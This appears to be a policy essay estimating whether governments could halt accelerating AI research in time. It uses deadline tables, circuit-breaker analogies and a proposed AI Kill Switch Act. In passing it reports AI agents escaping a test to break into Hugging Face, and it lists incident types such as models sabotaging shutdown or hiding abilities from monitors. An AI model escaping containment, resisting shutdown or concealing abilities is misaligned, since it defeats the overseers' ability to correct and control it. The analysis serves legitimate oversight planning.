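| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 17.2 | All four | All except the 17-month law |
| 4.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 12.7 | All except the 17-month law | All except the 17-month law |
| 7.9 | 2 | 1.7 | 9.2 | All except the 17-month law | Order and 45-day law |
| 10.5 | 3 | 2.3 | 6.6 | Order and 45-day law | Order and 45-day law |
| 12.5 | 4 | 2.9 | 4.7 | Order and 45-day law | Order only |
| 14.0 | 5 | 3.9 | 3.2 | Order and 45-day law | None |
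| 15.1 | 6 | 5.1 | 2.0 | Order and 45-day law | None |
| 16.0 | 7 | 6.6 | 1.2 | Order only | None |
| 16.7 | 8 | 8.7 | 0.5 | Order only | None |
| 17.2 | 9 | 11.4 | 0 | None | None |

If the incident happens on the day of full automation, even the 17-month law meets the deadline, but only by about five days. The estimates are too imprecise for that difference to matter. With the extra 114 days, the law is more than three months late. The other three responses still have months to spare.

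An incident at month 10.5 is much harder to deal with, because the government has only 6.6 months to act. Progress at that point is just 2.3 times as fast as today, and people outside the company might not have noticed anything unusual. With the extra 114 days included, the order would stop the research at month 14.5, and the 45-day law would stop it at month 15.7. The eight-month law would not pass until month 18.5, about when the formula gives software of infinite quality.

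Including the 114 days, the order would come in time only if the incident happened by about month 13. The deadline for the incident would be about month 12 for the 45-day law and about month 5 for the eight-month law. The 17-month law would be in time only if the incident happened at least three and a half months before full automation.

Deciding takes only 7 of the order's 121 days. The government takes 84 days to learn of the incident, and companies take 30 to stop. Replacing the 45-day law with a one-week order saves 38 days, less than half of the 84 the government would save by learning of the incident at once. After a disaster that everyone sees immediately, deciding makes up a larger share of the delay.

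A temporary order that actually stops the research can also leave more time for a slower law. Suppose the incident happens at month 10.5 and the order halts everything for six months, the length the US Interior Department first planned for its drilling ban. The deadline then comes six months later, so the government has 12.6 months, which is enough for the eight-month law because it needs just under twelve. A three-month order like Germany's would leave only 9.6 months, which is too short unless the government extends the order.

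### Changing one assumption at a time

Every row of the next table includes the 114 days and changes one assumption. The last two columns are for an incident that happens when progress is about 2.3 times as fast as at the start, like the one at month 10.5.

| Assumption | Months until the pace is ten times its starting level | In time after an incident at the start | Months left after the later incident | In time after the later incident |
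|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central calculation | 17.2 | All except the 17-month law | 6.6 | Order and 45-day law |
| First doubling takes one month | 3.8 | None | 1.5 | None |
| Returns to research effort of 1.07 | About 85 | All four | About 32 | All four |
| Returns of 1 or less | Never | All four | Pace never gets that high | Does not arise |
| New systems arrive only every three months | 27 | All four | 12 | All except the 17-month law |

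**A faster start.** If the first doubling takes one month, the later ones shorten in proportion, and nine doublings take 3.8 months. The order then misses the deadline by about five days, even if the incident happens on the first day. Without the extra 114 days, both the order and the 45-day law would come in time after an incident at the start. After the later incident, a government would have about 45 days left, so the 45-day law would again take effect right around the deadline.

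The median jump in pace that Davidson and Houlden expect at full automation would cut the next doubling to eleven days, so one month is not an extreme assumption. If the first doubling is short because of such a jump, the deadline comes sooner than the table implies. A one-month doubling is 4.5 times as fast as one that takes 4.5 months, so progress would be ten times as fast as today after three doublings, or 2.3 months.

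**Lower returns.** If the returns to research effort, r, are 1 or less, progress never gets faster, so there is no deadline. Any restriction a government enforced, however late, would be in time by this measure.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates one return for efficiency, the work AI gets out of each chip, and another for capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22), but both intervals include values below 1. An intelligence explosion happened in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random.

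So on these estimates, there is about an even chance that returns are too low for an explosion. The biggest source of doubt is how fast efficiency has been improving, since published estimates differ by a factor of about ten. An explosion happened in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of those in the fifth with the slowest.

An explosion in this model can also be slow, because the definition requires only that progress keeps accelerating. If r were 1.07 in Chan and colleagues' formula, with everything else except λ unchanged, reaching the tenfold pace would take 47 doublings and about seven years. The software might reach its limits first, since Davidson and Houlden guess that its efficiency could double between 20 and 53 times. A legislature could act too late if r is 1.4 and still have plenty of time if it is 1.07, and researchers can't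 distinguish between the two values using the available data.

**A minimum length for each round.** Suppose the automated researchers improve only when a new system finishes training, every three months. Under the same formula, the pace then rises in steps, reaching 2.4 times the starting pace at month 15, 4.2 times at month 21, and ten times at month 27. The ten extra months would let the 17-month law come in time after an incident at the start. After the later incident, the eight-month law would come in time by about a week.

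These rounds delay the acceleration but don't cap it. Ord distinguishes the generation time, which is the length of a round, from the doubling time. The doubling time can keep shrinking while rounds stay the same length, as long as each round brings a larger gain than the last. In this example, the ninth round makes the software about three and a half times as good. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on three-month training runs to keep progress slow, although the company would have only four new systems a year to submit for approval.

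Davidson looked at the same problem in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought. In its spreadsheet model, when training runs started at 100 days, retraining made the explosion last about three times as long, and more than ten months unless the other assumptions were very extreme. When they started at 30 days, it lasted about twice as long, and more than seven months. If the incident happened at the start of the explosion, ten months would be enough time for an order or a 45-day law, but probably not for an eight-month law with the extra delays.

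Of these assumptions, r affects the conclusion most. Across its plausible range, the time a government has to act varies from a few months to unlimited. The length of the first doubling has the second-largest effect, and it is the only assumption in the table that makes even the one-week order too late.

### A different deadline

The point at which progress becomes ten times as fast is useful because the formula gives a date for it, but nothing special happens then. People might lose control of AI well before that date or keep control well after it. A government would care more about what AI systems can do than about the pace of progress.

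Suppose a restriction is too late once a company has the AI system that one more year of progress at today's pace would produce. That takes about 2.7 doublings, so the system exists by month 9.7. After an incident at the start, the order and the 45-day law would still come in time, even with the extra 114 days of delay. The eight-month law would pass at month 8 if the government learned of the incident at once, but with the extra delay, it would stop the research about two months too late. After an incident at month 10.5, all four responses would be too late, because the dangerous system would already exist.

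If the dangerous system were two years of progress away, it would exist by month 14.4, and an order prompted by an incident at month 10.5 would miss the deadline by about three days. If it were five years away, it would exist by month 18.3, only about a month later than the tenfold pace, despite representing far more progress. Choosing an earlier deadline therefore removes much more time than choosing a later one adds.

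Instead of choosing a deadline, a government could count how much progress happens while it responds. With all its delays, the order takes 121 days. If the incident happens at the start, AI advances in that time by about four months' worth of progress at today's pace. If it happens at month 10.5, AI advances by about eleven months' worth, or more than sixteen if the government uses the 45-day law, which is slower. By this measure, a late restriction still has some value because it prevents the progress that would have followed. But near the tenfold pace, each week of delay allows another ten weeks' worth of progress.

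Even the pace of progress depends on how people measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings, the usual measure of players' strength, have risen at a roughly steady rate. Elo is logarithmic, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody knows which scale is natural for general intelligence. In the calculation above, a doubling means the software does the same work with half the computing, or something equivalent, so systems that became ten times as efficient might not seem ten times as dangerous.

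Speed alone is also a poor guide to safety. A government with strong restrictions already in force might be safe at five times today's pace of AI progress, and even safeguards that keep up perfectly may have been inadequate from the start, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out.

### How a faster explosion might change the politics

So far the calculation has treated the government's delays as fixed. But politicians would react to the acceleration as it happened, which could make them act faster or slower.

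The main reason to expect faster action is that alarming incidents would probably become more frequent. If there were one for every two doublings, they would happen at months 7.9, 12.5, 15.1 and 16.7, and the gaps between them would shrink from 4.6 months to 1.6. A legislature that ignored one incident might find it hard to ignore the next three. The news would also affect people's jobs and savings, and politicians who had never thought about AI research would have to.

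But the same example shows why this might not help enough, because politics can speed up a great deal and still fall further behind. If voters need three incidents before they insist on a ban, they will do so at month 15.1, with two months left. Even a law passed in 45 days would have to take effect almost immediately. If voters need four incidents, only half a month will be left.

An acceleration would also give people reasons to oppose a halt. Chan and colleagues expect it could bring forward medical cures by years or decades. A politician who voted for a ban might have to explain to patients why their treatment would come later. Companies earning huge sums from the new systems could spend some of that money on lobbying, and governments that used the systems for defence might not want to give them up.

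Opponents could also use the technology itself. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access to the best systems might use them for targeted persuasion of key decision-makers. A company could also benefit without deceiving anyone, by using its AI to draft objections to every clause of a bill, prepare lawsuits in advance and find the legislators most likely to change their minds. The checks between companies and governments stop working if either side can vastly outthink the other.

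Foreign governments complicate this further. If one country's lead in AI began to look decisive, its rivals might threaten to attack while they still could. The leading country might respond by negotiating a halt, or by hurrying to finish before its rivals could act.

Nobody can yet say which of these effects would be stronger, because no government has faced a technology that improved this fast. The four responses in the table happened when technology was changing at an ordinary speed, so they are probably better guides to an incident at the start, when progress is still close to today's pace, than to one at month 15.

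Acting faster can also make decisions worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical twentieth century that happens ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that he and his colleagues would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours. A government that ordered every data centre to shut down within a day might act in time but cut off hospitals or start a confrontation with another country.

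### Could AI speed up government?

Governments could use AI too. Chan and colleagues recommend finding safe ways to build AI into policymaking, and cite research on AI that helps people find common ground in democratic deliberation. An AI system could draft a bill overnight, compare it with existing law, summarise thousands of public submissions and suggest compromises. It could also search a company's records for the cause of an incident, which would shorten the disclosure lag.

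How much time AI would save depends on what is causing the delay. Faster drafting would have saved Congress almost no time in 1938, because the drug bill was already five years old. New Zealand spent 17 of its 27 days preparing its gun bill, so AI might have cut the total by more than half. AI seems most useful to a government that already agrees on what it wants.

In the central calculation, a government has 6.6 months to act after an incident at month 10.5. If AI halved the eight months needed to pass a law but the other delays stayed at 114 days, the total would be 7.7 months, which is too long. If AI halved those delays too, the total would fall to 5.9 months, with about three weeks to spare. So a moderate speedup could bring a law into force in time, but only if it applied to the investigation and enforcement as well as the legislature.

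Some of the remaining delay would come from fixed schedules, which AI could not speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example from the Covid pandemic. The US drug regulator, the FDA, held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its main trial results, possibly in part because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A legislature could shorten such notice periods, but they exist partly to give people a hearing, and a German court overturned the order to close the Biblis reactors partly because officials had skipped a hearing.

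People also need time to understand what they are deciding. An AI adviser could explain a bill to every legislator at once, but legislators would still have to read the explanation, question it and decide whether to trust it. That decision would be difficult if the adviser came from a company the bill would restrict. Using AI reliably to oversee other AI is an unsolved problem, and Chan and colleagues report that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

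The government's tools would probably also be worse than the company's, because a government may take months to buy and approve a system that the company already uses internally. With a six-month delay, officials at month 15 would be using software from month 9, which in the central calculation is less than a tenth as good as the company's. The government could demand earlier access, but it would then rely on the newest and least tested systems to help decide whether those systems were safe.

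## Powers and triggers prepared in advance

A government can avoid most of the decision lag with a standby power, which defines in advance what counts as an emergency, who may act and what must stop. Stock exchanges already have rules like this, and their automatic trading halts take effect within seconds. Several groups have proposed similar arrangements for AI, but Congress has not passed any of them. A trigger aimed at an intelligence explosion would also need a reliable measure of how much AI research is done by AI, and no government has one.

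### How stock markets halt themselves

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes. At the lowest point of this "flash crash", the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 9%. Prices in the most important futures contract stopped falling after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

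American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, the year after a much worse crash. But these required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow, so they were not triggered on 6 May. The exchanges then proposed a rule that would pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10% within five minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, approved the rule on 10 June, 35 days after the crash.

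Regulators have since refined the rules. Each share now has a permitted price range based on its recent average price, and trading in that share pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the range for 15 seconds. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and each halt began and ended automatically.

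The decision that took 35 days in 2010 now takes no time. But share prices are public and exact, and a 15-minute halt does little harm. An AI regulator would have much poorer information and would have to impose much longer halts. Perez argues that any rule for stopping AI must settle who may order the stop, what evidence should trigger it, whose knowledge counts, and what happens if it fails.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

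Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill comes closest to answering those questions. The draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack, so the sponsors were able to introduce the bill soon afterwards.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The secretary would act through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and would first have to determine that one of these incidents had happened:

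- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a model down.
- A model's unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- A model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to obey as soon as practicable and preserve the model's weights and records. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. A federal appeals court could review it later. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day, or about $600 million a month, whereas Illinois's highest fine is $3 million.

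The bill would shorten the decision and compliance lags after a disaster, because companies would have to maintain the technical ability to shut a model down before they were ordered to do so. But it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion might cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened during a test. Government lawyers could argue that the test ended once the agents escaped, but the bill's text does not settle this.

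The bill also does little about research. An order to stop running a model would interrupt any research the model was doing, but the company could move the work to another model. The listed actions do not include stopping a training run. The list is not exhaustive, so the secretary might still order a run to stop, but the company would probably challenge the order. The bill covers companies that offer a covered system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from such technology, so a company might also argue that the bill does not cover a model used only internally.

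If AI research accelerated without a mishap, the Kill Switch Act would give the government no power to act, because there would be no incident to trigger it. The FRONTIER Act would go further by allowing emergency orders on a model's development and internal use. The Kill Switch Act also sets no time limit on an order and no test for lifting one, so a secretary could keep a model switched off indefinitely.

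### Plans for reports, exercises and treaties

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requirements that a company must meet before it continues automating its research, such as reliably monitoring the AI systems that do the research or limiting how much its systems' capabilities increase in a given period. They also suggest that governments, AI companies and data centre operators prepare ways to pause specific research workloads.

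This could be much less disruptive than shutting down a product, because customers could keep using existing models. A limit on the pace would also address a smooth acceleration, which the Kill Switch Act does not cover. In their central calculation, a limit of twice today's pace would take effect about nine and a half months after full automation, almost eight months before the tenfold pace. But Chan and colleagues list options for policymakers without saying which official should have the power or what number should trigger it.

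*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on being able to regulate well later. (Winter also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper.) *Radical Optionality* proposes no new powers to halt anything, but it calls for companies to report to government, auditors to check the reports, and the law to protect whistleblowers. It also suggests a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call in during an emergency.

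These measures would shorten the disclosure lag, and officials who already understood the technology could draft rules faster. But a legislature might still have to vote on any halt. Winter and Bullock left out wider emergency powers because they fear governments would abuse them.

Emergency planners have instead started with an AI system that has already escaped human control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on how to define these incidents and on their warning signs, and that developers write procedures for escalating an alarm and rehearse them regularly. RAND also runs exercises in which participants play senior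 American officials advising on an AI crisis. Rehearsals can show who would be waiting for others to act, but they don't give anyone legal powers.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants governments to act without waiting for an incident. The group presents its scenario *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners. The two countries would still advance research on controlling AI, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

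| Arrangement | Who may act | On what evidence | What stops | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market halt | Exchange computers | A sharp price movement | Trading | Automatically, usually within 15 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has happened | One company's model | Not specified |
| Chan and colleagues | Not specified | Reports on automation and the pace of progress | Specific research workloads | When the company meets safety requirements |
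| Winter and Bullock | Elected governments and their regulators | Reports, audits and tests | Nothing until they decide | Left to later rules |
| Somani and colleagues | Developers and governments | Warning signs still to be agreed | The system out of control | Not specified |
| Plan A | The United States and China | Shared concern; no incident needed | Frontier research, temporarily | When both are confident of safety |

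The stock-market halt is the only arrangement in the table with an exact trigger and an exact end.

### Companies' own if-then commitments

Many AI companies have published their own triggers, promising to add safeguards or stop if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that China require such policies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have already published a model policy with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

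Companies' promises to pause are often vague. For example, Magic, which develops coding models, says it will delay or pause development "in the worst case" if a risk passes a red line. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that part of Magic's policy at 25% because it set no explicit threshold for pausing and did not define sufficient containment.

A company can also withdraw a promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. On 24 February 2026 it dropped that pledge in a new policy. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In a close race, it would rarely have such a lead.

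Anthropic did pause some risky training that August despite having dropped the pledge, but a government could no longer count on it to stop. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, had taken effect on 1 January. It did not prevent Anthropic from dropping the pledge, because each company writes its own framework. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, which would avoid the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone.

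If-then commitments are still useful as drafts of binding rules. A legislature could take a threshold that companies have already tested and make it law, which would leave less to argue about after a disaster. The EU's code of practice asks companies to define at least one level of risk that their models have not yet reached and to estimate when the models might reach it. Officials could use those estimates to prepare a response in advance.

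### What a trigger would have to measure

Officials cannot use any of these powers to respond to an accelerating research programme unless they know that it is accelerating. The share of research that AI does and the speed at which algorithms improve are probably the two most useful figures for a trigger, among those that Chan and colleagues want companies to report.

A trigger based on the share of work that AI does could operate before full automation, when the government still has the most time to act. Anthropic's figure for this share rose by about five percentage points a month between March and August 2026. At that rate, which may not last, a trigger set at 50% would operate in about January 2027. But a company could stay below the threshold by having employees approve each step without really supervising it.

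The pace of progress is a more direct measure of what matters, but officials might learn of it late. Suppose a halt is due when progress reaches twice its starting pace, the order takes a week and compliance takes 30 days. If quarterly reports delayed the news by three months, research in the central calculation would stop at about month 13.7, still three and a half months before progress reached ten times its starting pace.

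If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, progress would reach twice its starting pace after 2.1 months and ten times after 3.8. Quarterly reports would come much too late, and even with monthly reports the halt could come about two weeks past the deadline. Weekly reports would leave about eight days to spare, but weekly measurements of progress are erratic, so they would cause more false alarms.

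Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests setting the threshold for reporting a capability well below the threshold for stopping, so that officials have time to investigate. Her proposals concern a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches humans at all intellectual tasks, but a regulator could copy this one. She found that OpenAI planned to test its models at every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

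In the central calculation, a company that tested at every doubling would start by running a round of tests every four and a half months and end by running one every two weeks. Tests that take people a month to run and interpret would by then be too slow.

Fast communication is easier to arrange. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In the Medicare case, a similar channel from AI laboratories would have saved weeks after OpenAI found the intrusion.

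### How a standby power could go wrong

**False alarms.** Automatic rules sometimes stop things that should have continued. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times, which made some funds harder to price. Defenders of circuit breakers can reply that a short halt does little harm compared with a crash. A mistaken two-week halt to AI research would also do little harm at today's pace, because it would lose only two weeks of progress. If research were ten times faster, the same halt would lose what now takes 20 weeks, and a company would fight much harder to prevent it.

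Some halts would need to last longer than others. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends circuit breakers that reset quickly for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise. If a system is deliberately resisting human control, though, he thinks the restrictions must remain until people have removed the threat, because lifting them earlier would restore the original danger. Officials may not know which kind of incident they face when the halt begins, so a sensible compromise would be a halt that ends automatically unless they present new evidence to an independent body.

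A government could abuse its power against a company it dislikes. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed mechanism might let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Winter and Bullock point to a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for legal negotiating positions. They also concede that officials might want these powers in a real emergency.

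A precise trigger that applied equally to all companies would leave less room for favouritism. The Kill Switch Act is better in this respect than the export controls used against Anthropic in June, because it requires an incident and a report to Congress, and allows for court review. But its definition of an incident includes any unintended goal, which an unfriendly secretary could interpret broadly, and the company's first appeal goes to the official who issued the order.

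**Thresholds can become outdated or be gamed.** SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its leading reasoning system. The Kill Switch Act uses the same $100 million figure, though it requires the cybersecurity agency to update the Act's definitions every year.

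Annual updates to a computing limit might barely be enough at today's pace. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the upper estimate, a limit of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^23 within a year to catch equally capable models. During an intelligence explosion, it would have to fall even faster. Measuring abilities or the pace of research instead would avoid this problem, but companies would have more ways to influence those measurements.

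People may also change their behaviour because they know where the trigger is. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on the first day and again on the fourth, when trading lasted less than half an hour, and regulators suspended the rule that night. Many observers thought investors were rushing to sell before the halt. AI companies might similarly rush to finish a large training run before a limit took effect, and Barnett warns that countries expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

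Officials can be reluctant to use powers they already have, because they will be blamed immediately if they stop a leading company by mistake but may never have to answer for waiting. American regulators had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash but waited until after the second. An automatic trigger removes this hesitation, but few politicians would accept one that could halt a major industry.

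Another option is to require developers to get permission to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that they stop at set checkpoints and make a positive case that the next stage is safe. If officials could not agree, the research would remain stopped. She would also let both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause. Gruetzemacher adds that officials will be more willing to shut down infrastructure if they have prepared food, medicine and power supplies for the disruption. These preparations matter less if the halt covers only research workloads, which would be a good reason to design a halt that way.

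A standby power in one country cannot halt research in another. Plan A addresses this by making the restriction joint from the start. A weaker version might be a national power that takes full effect only when a rival adopts the same trigger. China has begun to prepare. Zhang and colleagues report that its national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, though its current AI rules mainly concern harmful content and ordinary security.

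### Preparing before there is a disaster

Preparing powers in advance still takes political will, because legislators must pass the law that creates them. Stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers only after the crash of 1987, and improved them only after the flash crash of 2010. The response to the flash crash is encouraging, because regulators acted within five weeks even though most prices had recovered the same afternoon. But the SEC already had authority over the exchanges' rules, so it did not need a new law. No American agency has similar authority over AI research.

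Even modest preparation can fail. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies building the most advanced AI systems to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

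Passing new laws is even harder. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act by the end of 2026, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), but it still had not become law in December.

The measures that are easiest to pass would also save the least time in deciding whether to impose restrictions. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that even a government opposed to restrictive regulation should make policymakers more aware of AI risks and able to respond quickly (CNAS (2025)). Reports, exercises and expert staff would serve that purpose without restricting companies. A power to stop a company's research would be harder to pass, and its opponents would have time to organise against it before a disaster weakened their position.

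Some powers become less effective if governments wait to use them. Barnett points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, but running one takes only a few. A government can therefore restrict training much more easily than it can contain a finished model that can automate AI research. It would have to establish a standby power over training, and use it, before a company finished training such a model.

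Congress could require measurements first and add the power to halt later. If it began requiring companies in 2027 to report on the automation of their research, officials would begin to learn what normal progress looked like and which warning signs were reliable. After an incident, Congress could add a trigger based on a threshold that had already been tested. Supporters would still have to win a vote in the middle of a crisis, but they would avoid months of argument about what to measure.
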